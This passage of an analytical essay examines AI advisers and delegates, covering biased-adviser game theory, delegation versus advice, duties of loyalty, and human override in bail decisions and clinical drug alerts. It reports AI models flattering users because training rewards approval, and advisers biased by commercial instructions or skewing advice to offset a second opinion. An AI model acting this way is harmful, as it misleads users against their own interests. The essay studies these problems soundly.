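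Participants then discussed personal conflicts, including some from their own lives, with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister probably wants to hear that she behaved well, but if she thought about it, she would also want to preserve the relationship. A flattering adviser satisfies the first wish and undermines the second. The provider benefits because a satisfied user returns. Her stated wishes and the provider's interests therefore both favor flattery, which conflicts with what she would want on reflection. A provider that simply gives users what they ask for can do this kind of harm without intending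 to.

Training encourages AI advisers to flatter their users. Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and so do automated judges trained on their ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

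Flattery also makes an adviser's agreement almost useless as evidence. An adviser might approve 90 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones. If a user thought her plan had an even chance of being good, the adviser's approval should raise her estimate only to 53 per cent. Its disapproval would be rarer but more informative, and should lower her estimate to 33 per cent.

### When the adviser's bias is known

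Providers can also have commercial motives. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) warn that a company might programme an adviser to nudge users towards whatever benefits the company or its business partners. Economists have a precise theory of how much a person can learn from such an adviser if she knows which way it is biased.

Suppose a car owner asks an adviser how much to spend on repairs. The best amount for her is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser's provider takes a commission from garages, so the adviser always prefers that she spend £50 more than the best amount. With £1,000 as the unit, the best amount θ lies between 0 and 1 and the adviser's bias b is 0.05. If she spends y, her loss is (y − θ)² and the adviser's loss is (y − θ − b)².

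She knows about the £50, but she can't correct for it just by subtracting it, because an adviser that expected this would name a figure £100 too high. If she then subtracted £100, the adviser would add more, and soon any exact figure would be useless to her.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser under this suspicion can convey only which of several ranges contains the best amount. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

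When the car owner hears a range, she does best to spend the amount in the middle of it. The ranges hold up only if the adviser never gains by naming the wrong one. At each boundary, the amount the adviser would like her to spend must therefore lie exactly halfway between the middles of the two neighbouring ranges. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the boundaries, this gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is 4b, or £200, wider than the one below it. If the lowest of three ranges has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.133. Four ranges won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. The adviser can therefore send at most three messages that mean different things.

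| Message | Best amount lies between | She spends |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | £0 and £133 | £67 |
| "A moderate amount" | £133 and £467 | £300 |
| "A lot" | £467 and £1,000 | £733 |

When the best amount is exactly £133, the adviser wants her to spend £183. That is about £117 from both £67 and £300, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate. Because it always wants her to spend more than the best amount, its messages are vaguest when they recommend spending a lot.

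Her expected loss is the sum of the cubes of the three widths divided by 12, or about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical error of £126. With no advice, she would spend £500 every time, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, and a typical error of £289. Advice from a slightly biased source is much better than none, but here a £50 bias leads to a typical error about two and a half times as large.

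The damage comes from both the adviser's bias and the way it chooses its words. If it named the amount it preferred without considering how she would react, she could subtract £50 and lose nothing. Crawford and Sobel's adviser chooses its message to influence her decision, so it is a persuader by the earlier definition of advice.

### When delegating beats taking advice

The car owner could also give the adviser her bank card and let it decide how much to spend. It would then have no reason to be vague, and it would spend exactly £50 too much every time. Her expected loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it is when she takes advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that a person does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to take its advice, as long as their interests don't conflict too much relative to the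 person's uncertainty.

| Adviser's bias | Distinct messages | Her loss if she takes advice | Her loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| £50 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| £100 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| £200 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| £270 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| £300 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Once the bias reaches £250, the adviser sends the same message whatever it knows, so she learns nothing from it. Delegating is still slightly better than deciding uninformed until the bias passes about £289, or 0.29 of the interval. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One possible explanation is that a proposal she can veto is still partly a message, so the agent has a reason to shape it for her approval.

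These results suggest that delegation is sometimes safer than advice, and Zhu and colleagues also measured an advantage for delegates in their bargaining experiment. But the results above depend on assumptions that AI advisers seldom meet. The most important is that the car owner knows the agent's bias. If she doesn't, her expected loss from delegating is the average of the squared bias, which can be high even when the biases average zero. If an agent overspends by £300 half the time and underspends by £300 the other half, it has no bias on average, but she would do better to spend £500 without asking anyone.

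A language model's bias comes from its training and from the provider's instructions. It may vary by subject, and the provider may not have measured it. If the model flatters users, its bias also varies with what each user already thinks. Some advisers to AI agents are malicious. It is therefore unsafe to apply Dessein's comparison to a language model by guessing the size of its bias, b.

The simple case also assumes that the adviser knows the best amount exactly and offers no proof. An AI delegate that misjudges the car's condition will add its own errors to the £50, with nobody there to catch them. An adviser can send a photograph of a worn brake disc. The car owner can then check the evidence instead of taking the adviser's word, which removes part of the reason for the three vague messages.

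### A second adviser

A person who doubts an adviser's recommendation, such as a garage's, can check it with her chatbot at any time and in seconds. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ask how the adviser should respond if it knows she may do this.

In one model, an adviser wants a decision-maker's final decision to be as close as possible to a target. The decision-maker averages her own first guess with the recommendations she has received, weighting each by how much she trusts it. The adviser can predict what the decision-maker's chatbot will recommend, perhaps by asking the same chatbot, but doesn't know whether she will consult it.

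Suppose a garage's adviser aims to get a customer to spend £500, which is also her own first guess, while her chatbot would recommend £300. She spends the average of the opinions she has, including her own. If she never consults the chatbot, the adviser recommends £500 and she spends £500. If she always consults it, the adviser recommends £700 and she still spends £500, so the second opinion makes no difference to what she spends. If she consults it half the time, the adviser's best recommendation is about £562. She then spends £531 when she doesn't check and £454 when she does.

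The arithmetic is the same whether £500 is the right amount for her or merely the most profitable one for the garage. A second opinion therefore gives her little protection against an adviser that can predict both that she will ask for one and what it will be. Uncertainty limits the adviser's control. With these weights, its expected miss is greatest when she consults the chatbot six times in ten. If the adviser can only partly predict the chatbot's answer, it misses by more. Even an honest adviser does some harm here, because it exaggerates to offset the chatbot, which misleads people who rely on the adviser alone.

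The general formula for the recommendation shows what drives the exaggeration:

recommendation = r + (r − μ)/A + Δ(r − S)

Here r is the adviser's target, μ is the advisee's first guess, S is the chatbot's recommendation, and A is her trust in the adviser relative to her trust in her own guess. The number Δ measures how strongly the adviser pushes back against the chatbot, and it rises steadily with the chance that she consults the chatbot. But as her trust in the chatbot grows, Δ first rises and then falls, because an adviser with little influence left gains little by exaggerating.

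Real people are probably somewhere between this decision-maker, who takes every recommendation at face value, and the one in Crawford and Sobel's theory, who suspects everything. Liu and Sinchaisri tested 69 participants in a forecasting game, run as a university course assignment, that showed fixed recommendations under the names of a city's official AI and a personal AI. When participants saw both, they gave about 35 per cent of the weight to their own first forecast, 37 per cent to the official AI and 28 per cent to the personal one.

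Small obstacles discouraged many participants from getting a second opinion. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's forecast, they obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds. With ten-character codes the figure fell to 25 per cent, partly because many who tried ran out of time. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 participants never obtained the forecast and three always did. A provider may be able to keep users from consulting other advisers just by making the comparison slightly tedious.

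The researchers also had the official AI offset the personal AI's error. The average error of the final forecasts fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the benefit is not established. The offset relied on the right answer, which a real adviser would not know.

### What a duty of loyalty would require

Human professionals who advise on money or law often owe their clients a duty of loyalty, meaning they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, explores how an AI agent could meet a similar standard. It draws on the American law of agency, in which two parties agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Because software can't take on such an obligation, Consumer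 Reports treats the AI and the company or charity that operates it as a single system, and relies on the operator to guarantee its loyalty.

The proposal mainly concerns delegates that book travel or buy goods, but much of it also applies to advisers. The operator's own rules would have to put users first. The operator could use their data only for their benefit, and its instructions to the model could not favour a business partner. If the adviser consulted other AI systems, it would have to resist any attempt by them to turn it against the user. For the car owner, this means the adviser's operator would earn the same however much she spent.

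Disclosure is a weaker remedy. The car owner in Crawford and Sobel's theory already knows about the £50, yet she still gets only one of three vague messages. She can use her knowledge of the bias to decide when to ignore the adviser altogether, but exact advice becomes believable only if the bias is removed. The provider would also gain from believable advice. In the example, the adviser's expected loss would fall from about 0.018 when the owner suspects it to 0.0025 if it could bind itself to tell the truth. A loyalty duty that outsiders can enforce is one way for a provider to make that promise credible.

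Someone would have to check that the provider kept its commitment to serve the user's interests. Erler and Müller suggest detailed reasons for every recommendation, and certification, which they say is already starting for AI financial advisers in Norway. An auditor could also ask an adviser the same question twice, changing only the commission in the provider's instructions. If the recommendation changed, the adviser would have failed. The test would miss a bias that came from training, so the auditor would also need to compare the adviser's recommendations with those of independent experts.

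A duty of loyalty doesn't settle whether an adviser should serve the user's interests or preferences when they conflict. Consumer Reports refers to both users' interests and their explicit preferences, but a chatbot that flatters users can satisfy their preferences while harming their interests. To cover flattery, the duty would have to forbid providers from training advisers on user approval alone, or at least require them to test how users fare afterwards. For example, a provider could check whether the woman who quarrelled with her sister is speaking to her a month later.

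The adviser also owes this duty only to its user. An adviser perfectly loyal to the warehouse manager owes the night packers nothing, and if she wants to dismiss them for a bad reason, it will help her do so effectively. Only an outside standard protects them, such as employment law or a moral filter she can't switch off. A good adviser needs loyalty to its user and a few limits that no user can change, and someone other than the provider should have a say in what those limits are.

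## The power to override advice, and how people use it

A duty of loyalty does nothing about honest mistakes. If an adviser recommends the wrong drug in good faith, the patient's main protection is the clinician's power to override the recommendation. She really has that power only if:

1. she has the authority to refuse;
2. she has the time and information to judge whether she should; and
3. her refusal takes effect.

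To override advice, a person needs authority, time and information, and the refusal must have an effect. A junior doctor has no authority to refuse if the hospital forbids departures from the recommended drug. A clinician with ten seconds per order has the authority but not the time, and one who sees a drug's name without the kidney test behind it lacks information. It is easy to forget that a refusal may have no effect. A clinician may click "reject" after the pharmacy has already sent up the dose, or the software may show the same order again every hour until a tired colleague signs it. Some laws require that a person be able to override certain AI systems, but it is easier for a law to grant that authority than to ensure people have time to use it.

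Refusing advice is also easier than stopping an action. The clinician can leave a recommendation unanswered and return to it later, but if an order takes effect unless she vetoes it within ten minutes, she has to notice it, judge it and act in that time. If she stops the order after the patient has received the first dose, she can prevent only later doses.

Shutting the system down is a blunter power than overriding a single recommendation, because it also stops the good recommendations and the warnings. A hospital that could only switch its software off would probably tolerate a lot of bad advice before doing so. Hospitals still need the switch in case the software starts making the same mistake with every patient.

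### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure reliance on numerical advice by asking someone for an estimate, giving her advice and then asking again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance she moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A baker expects to sell 100 loaves on Saturday. Her adviser says 140, and she settles on 112. The weight she gave the advice is (112 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

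The measure can be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the baker had first said 139 and then changed to 141, her weight of advice would be 2. In one of their analyses, Liu and Sinchaisri therefore left out rounds where the advice was within five units of the participant's first forecast. They set any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Setting negative weights to 0 hides cases where people moved away from the advice. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice was good.

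In most of these experiments, people favour their own first view over the advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. Over more than a hundred samples, the average weight people gave the advice was about 0.39. It rose to 0.48 when the experimenters presented the adviser as an expert. People gave a supposedly poor adviser almost as much weight (0.32) as one they knew nothing about (0.37).

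The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates halves the expected squared error. Giving advice less weight than this does little harm if the adviser is no better than the decision-maker. At a weight of 0.3, her expected squared error is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent of what it would be without advice, so she still gets most of the benefit. A low weight does much more harm if the adviser is much better. If the adviser's typical error is a third of hers, the best weight is 0.9, which cuts her expected squared error to a tenth, whereas a weight of 0.3 only halves it.

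Discounting advice may still be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants also live outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can end very badly. A participant who gives a stranger's estimate a weight of 0.3 loses a little money in the experiment, but the same caution would serve her well with an adviser who earns a commission.

People seem to treat AI advice much like human advice in this respect. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, the 69 participants gave about as much weight to the two AI advisers as to a human expert. The averages differed by 0.06 or less, and none of the differences was statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

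People can like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models instructed to persuade did raise donations. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that advice influences people less than persuasion does.

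### The arithmetic of override

Whether overriding helps depends on which advice people reject. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician rejects 8 of its 10 wrong recommendations and 12 of its 90 right ones. If every rejection reverses the outcome, she makes 90 − 12 + 8 = 86 right decisions. That is four fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation, even though she catches most of the mistakes and accepts most of the good advice.

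Let p be the adviser's accuracy, c the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, and f the share of right ones she rejects. Overriding raises accuracy only if

(1 − p) × c > p × f

In the example, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.12. In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be correct, and only 8 of her 20 were. Zhang's formula for models that revise their own answers has the same form.

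The table shows what happens if the same clinician, with the same habits, works with better and worse advisers.

| Adviser right, of 100 | Wrong advice she rejects | Right advice she rejects | Her right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 10.7 | 85.3 |
| 90 | 8 | 12 | 86 |
| 95 | 4 | 12.7 | 86.3 |
| 99 | 0.8 | 13.2 | 86.6 |

Her checking raises accuracy by more than five percentage points with the weakest adviser but lowers it by more than twelve with the strongest. If the hospital replaced an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time with one that is right 99 per cent of the time, her accuracy would rise by little more than one point. In practice she would probably reject less advice as she came to trust the new adviser, but then she would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

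The example makes overriding advice easier for her by including only two options, since rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With five antibiotics to choose from, she might reject a bad recommendation and pick another bad drug. If she chose well after only half of her correct rejections, she would make 82 right decisions in total.

An AI adviser can help people override it more accurately by being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how likely they were to state more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. The higher that chance, the more often the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Each ten-point rise in it went with a gain of about two points in their joint accuracy over the better of the two.

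### Why keep an override that lowers accuracy

A count of right decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose one of the clinician's eight correct rejections stopped a drug that would have killed the patient, and the other mistakes would only have prolonged an infection. Her overrides then caused 12 ordinary mistakes and prevented seven ordinary ones and a death. A death is more than five times as bad as an ordinary mistake, so the overrides were worth having. Weighing mistakes by severity supports her overrides only if she is good at catching the severe ones, and it counts against her if she catches trivial mistakes but misses fatal ones.

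The person being advised may also know things the adviser doesn't. A patient with a recorded penicillin allergy might tell her doctor that she took amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, last winter without any trouble. An adviser working from the record alone can't use that fact, and its average accuracy is a poor guide when the doctor has just learned something decisive.

Finally, some decisions may be legitimate only if a person is responsible for them. A defendant jailed before trial can reasonably want somebody to hear her and answer for the decision, even if a formula would be right slightly more often. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) gives human agency and accountability as reasons why humans, despite their known weaknesses, still make many consequential decisions. Legitimacy is a weaker reason to keep the override when the person in charge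 approves every recommendation without reading it.

### An experiment with an adviser, a coach and a delegate

Zhu and colleagues used a bargaining experiment to measure what people gain and lose by keeping the final say. The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours. A colour could be worth more to one player than to another, but nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

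Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of AI help: an Advisor that proposed moves, a Coach that criticised the moves players came up with, and a Delegate that made moves players could not veto. On any turn, players could choose to play without the AI.

The model behind all three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the game better than people. In simulations, groups of only AI agents captured 59.5 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 53.7 per cent for groups of people in an earlier study. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the players this.

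| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Group's gains compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | |

Players who liked the Advisor often mentioned control. One wrote that the Advisor helped when the strategy became less obvious and added, "I also like that I still have full control." But only access to the Delegate raised the group's gains significantly (p = 0.033), and that result was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

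They attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players asked the Advisor for help with 55 per cent of their offers and changed 29 per cent of the offers it suggested, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Players mostly ignored the Coach. Only 30.5 per cent changed an offer after hearing its comments, and when players had to accept or decline someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96 per cent of the time.

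The filter is probably only part of the explanation. By a rough calculation, 39 per cent of all offers in Advisor games went out exactly as the AI proposed them, compared with 48.5 per cent in Delegate games, which is not a huge difference. Accepted trades that began with the AI's help were worth nearly the same in Advisor games (3.20) as in Delegate games (3.29). Most of the gap came from offers people made without help, which were worth 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games.

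Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers improved the market for everyone. They also acknowledge that when a Delegate was the only help on offer, the people who chose to play for themselves may have been good bargainers. Chance may also have played a part. An increase of 8.4 points would put the Delegate groups at about 62 per cent of the possible gains, more than the AI agents achieved without people involved.

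The conditions also favoured the Delegate, which made the move itself. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. With the Advisor or the Coach, a player had to read the response and decide what to do in the time that remained, so she had little time or information for overriding the advice.

The game was also a single session between strangers who could not talk freely. People tended to propose modest, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and earned fewer points as a result. For colleagues who will bargain again next month, making an offer that looks fair may be worth losing those points.

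Under Dessein's theory, delegation should have an advantage here, because the agent was better at the game and had the same goal as the player. The experiment gives that prediction some support in one small market. It is better evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them, since the most popular kind of help had almost no effect on the group's gains.

### People and AI together

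The bargaining result fits a pattern in a much larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison is rather strict, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by luck, but it is the right one for someone who could use either the person or the AI.

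The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did much better than the person (g = 0.74) but worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
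|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The people judging hotel reviews rejected more of the AI's right answers than wrong ones, while the people identifying birds rejected more wrong answers than right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one probably can't tell when the AI has misjudged one.

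This is a problem for keeping a person in charge as a safeguard, because people override advice best when they are better at the task than the adviser, which is when they need advice least. As advisers improve, more decisions will be like the hotel reviews, where the adviser was better than the person.

The type of task mattered too. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and possibly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second figure was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the first. Someone who is writing can keep the AI's good paragraphs and replace the bad ones, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no decision.

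Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Combinations did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

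AI agents did almost all of the work for that review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so it probably includes few results from the strongest models of 2026. Results within each review varied greatly, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital or court.

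### Judges and risk scores

Experiments usually give the person and the AI the same simple problem, but real decision-makers see more than the AI does. A judge may notice a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, *Man and Machine*). She may also be tired, or swayed by how the defendant behaves in court. Field studies can show whether the extra information makes overrides better or worse.

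The most detailed study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), concerns bail in a large American city, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The study examined whether judges reduced missed court dates and new arrests when they overrode these recommendations.

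Overrides are hard to evaluate because a judge may override the algorithm when she thinks the city should release more people, which is a difference in policy and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm considered safest.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some released people whom others would have detained. The researchers used these differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

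Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 per cent. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm, and the rest did worse. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in cases that looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience, although the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and the bad ones gave more to race. The bad judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

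Abolishing overrides would therefore prevent some judges from improving on the algorithm's decisions. To identify those judges, a court would have to track what happened to the people each judge released, since counting overrides would not be enough. The study covers one city and one fairly simple algorithm, and judges there may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, where judges also weigh punishment and mercy, it would be much harder to call a departure from a risk score a mistake.

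Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She argues that this is because a judge who follows a recommendation risks less blame if the defendant offends again. Judges followed the recommendations unevenly, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

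Elections seem to make judges less willing to override some recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A judge has the same formal authority to refuse a recommendation before and after an election, but she may feel that refusing is riskier beforehand.

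Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. They also find little evidence on when these overrides help, so the bail study is valuable, but conclusions about that question rely heavily on a single study.

### Clinicians and drug alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact, and clinicians dismiss most of the warnings. Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts (92 per cent) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

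The physicians' reasons suggest that they rejected less of the software's advice than the number of overrides implies. In a third of the overrides, they said they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, and in another 27 per cent they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, then in more than half of the overrides the physician kept the prescription but followed the rest of the advice. However, some may just have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

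Clinicians are also right to dismiss many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which reviewers later judged 92 per cent clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed all 48 would have been right about 44 times, but would have missed the four or so significant alerts that the hospital bought the software to provide.

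Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that is meant to make clinicians check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital, but also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record.

False alerts waste clinicians' time, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after enough of them, clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. They still have the authority to refuse advice, and their refusals still take effect, but they have stopped judging whether the advice is right. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, about one in three alerts would have been worth reading, up from one in twelve.

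Clinicians override alerts less often when the alerts are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. The rate was 39 per cent for patients with the milder genetic problem and 30 per cent for those with the more serious one. It ranged from 4 per cent in emergency care to 57 per cent in rheumatology, where doctors treat long-term joint pain.

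The patient's history explains much of this. Clinicians overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only about 4 per cent of the rest, apparently because they assumed that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. The override rates don't show whether the clinicians were making good use of a fact that the alert underweighted or were overlooking the slow damage a drug can do to somebody who feels fine.

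A hospital could find out by experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) gives a method for comparing a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone when recommendations are randomly assigned to cases, and applies it to a trial of a bail algorithm. A hospital could do the same with its minor alerts, showing them for a random half of prescriptions and comparing how the patients fare. It could not ethically withhold warnings about dangerous interactions, so for those it would have to ask pharmacists to review a sample of overrides one by one.

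## Responsibility for decisions taken on an AI's advice

A hospital that tracks overrides can learn whose judgement to trust, but it still has to decide who is responsible when a decision causes harm. Suppose a clinician signs for the antibiotic her AI adviser recommended, and the patient has a dangerous reaction because the drug interacts with a medicine from another hospital. The patient's record omitted that medicine, the adviser checked only the record, and the clinician didn't ask about other medicines.

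### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. An AI adviser has it if a patient would have received a different drug without its advice. A faulty pump can also be causally responsible for an outcome without being to blame. Moral responsibility means being a fair target for blame or praise, which normally requires understanding what one is doing and having some control over it.

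Professional responsibility comes with a role. A licensing body can suspend a careless clinician even if all her patients recover. Legal responsibility means that a court or regulator can make someone pay money, stop what they are doing or explain it. The table shows who can bear each kind. The provider is the company that supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the hospital.

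| Responsibility | AI system | Provider | Deployer | Human decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moral | Disputed | Yes, at least through its staff | Yes, at least through its staff | Yes |
| Professional | No | Only staff in regulated professions | Only staff in regulated professions | Yes, in a regulated profession |
| Legal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A language model has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, though it can write an apology and its developer can retrain it. Nobody knows whether it understands harm in the way that blame requires. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap", because nobody could predict or control their behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. An AI that only advises seems to avoid this gap, since a person always makes the decision.

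One party's moral responsibility can also increase without reducing another's. A provider that knew its adviser ignored medicines from other hospitals, and did not disclose this, is more to blame than one that didn't know, but the clinician's blame for failing to ask is the same in both cases. Courts have to divide damages between the parties, which may be why people tend to think of blame as something to divide.

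### The argument that whoever decides is responsible

The usual reason for holding the clinician responsible is that she made the decision. The argument has four premises:

1. She chose freely, since nobody forced her to follow the advice.
2. She could have checked the advice.
3. She had an alternative, such as another drug or a call to the pharmacist.
4. Anyone who freely does something that she could have checked and avoided is responsible for the result.

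The first three closely match the tests for whether a person can really override advice, so the argument doesn't apply to someone who has that power only formally.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that she alone is responsible. That conclusion requires a fifth premise, that one person's free choice cancels the responsibility of everyone who influenced it. Few people would accept this about human advisers. A surgeon who carelessly recommends the wrong operation can't excuse himself by pointing out that the patient consented. A provider that disclaims all responsibility because "the user makes the final decision" is relying on the fifth premise.

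The second premise is doubtful when the adviser is far more accurate than the clinician. Suppose the adviser is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. If she rejected many right recommendations along with the wrong ones, as in the earlier example, she would make 134 mistakes, compared with 10 if she accepted everything. If the hospital blames her for those 10, it encourages the habits that lead to 134. She is still responsible for what she can see and the adviser can't, such as the pills in the patient's handbag. But the hospital chose the adviser, so it should know how often the adviser is wrong and about which patients.

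A shortage of time makes the second premise ambiguous. If a clinician has an hour to review 120 recommended orders and a proper check takes five minutes, she could check any one of them, but only 12 in total. After an accident, it would be fairer to ask whether she chose sensibly which orders to check. Investigators look at a single order, which makes it seem obvious that she should have spent five minutes on it. Whoever set the workload is responsible for the orders she had no time to check.

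A person who follows false advice has an excuse unless she should have discovered that it was false. How much she should check depends on her role. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a damages claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The client had used AI tools for his research, and his solicitor relied on the results without looking up the cases. The judges said that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and clients pay lawyers partly to do so. A traveller who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds can't check the answer as easily, and nobody is paying her to check it.

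The argument fails in another way when the decision-maker is an executor. It may be free to reject the advice, it may be able to test a command before running it, and it may have other options. The fourth premise then implies that a program is responsible, but a program can't compensate anyone for a deleted database, so responsibility has to rest with people and companies for their earlier choices. Somebody decided that the executor could delete files without asking, even though none of them chose to delete the database. The deployer may find its own part especially hard to judge if it can't read the advice one model gave the other.

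### The moral crumple zone

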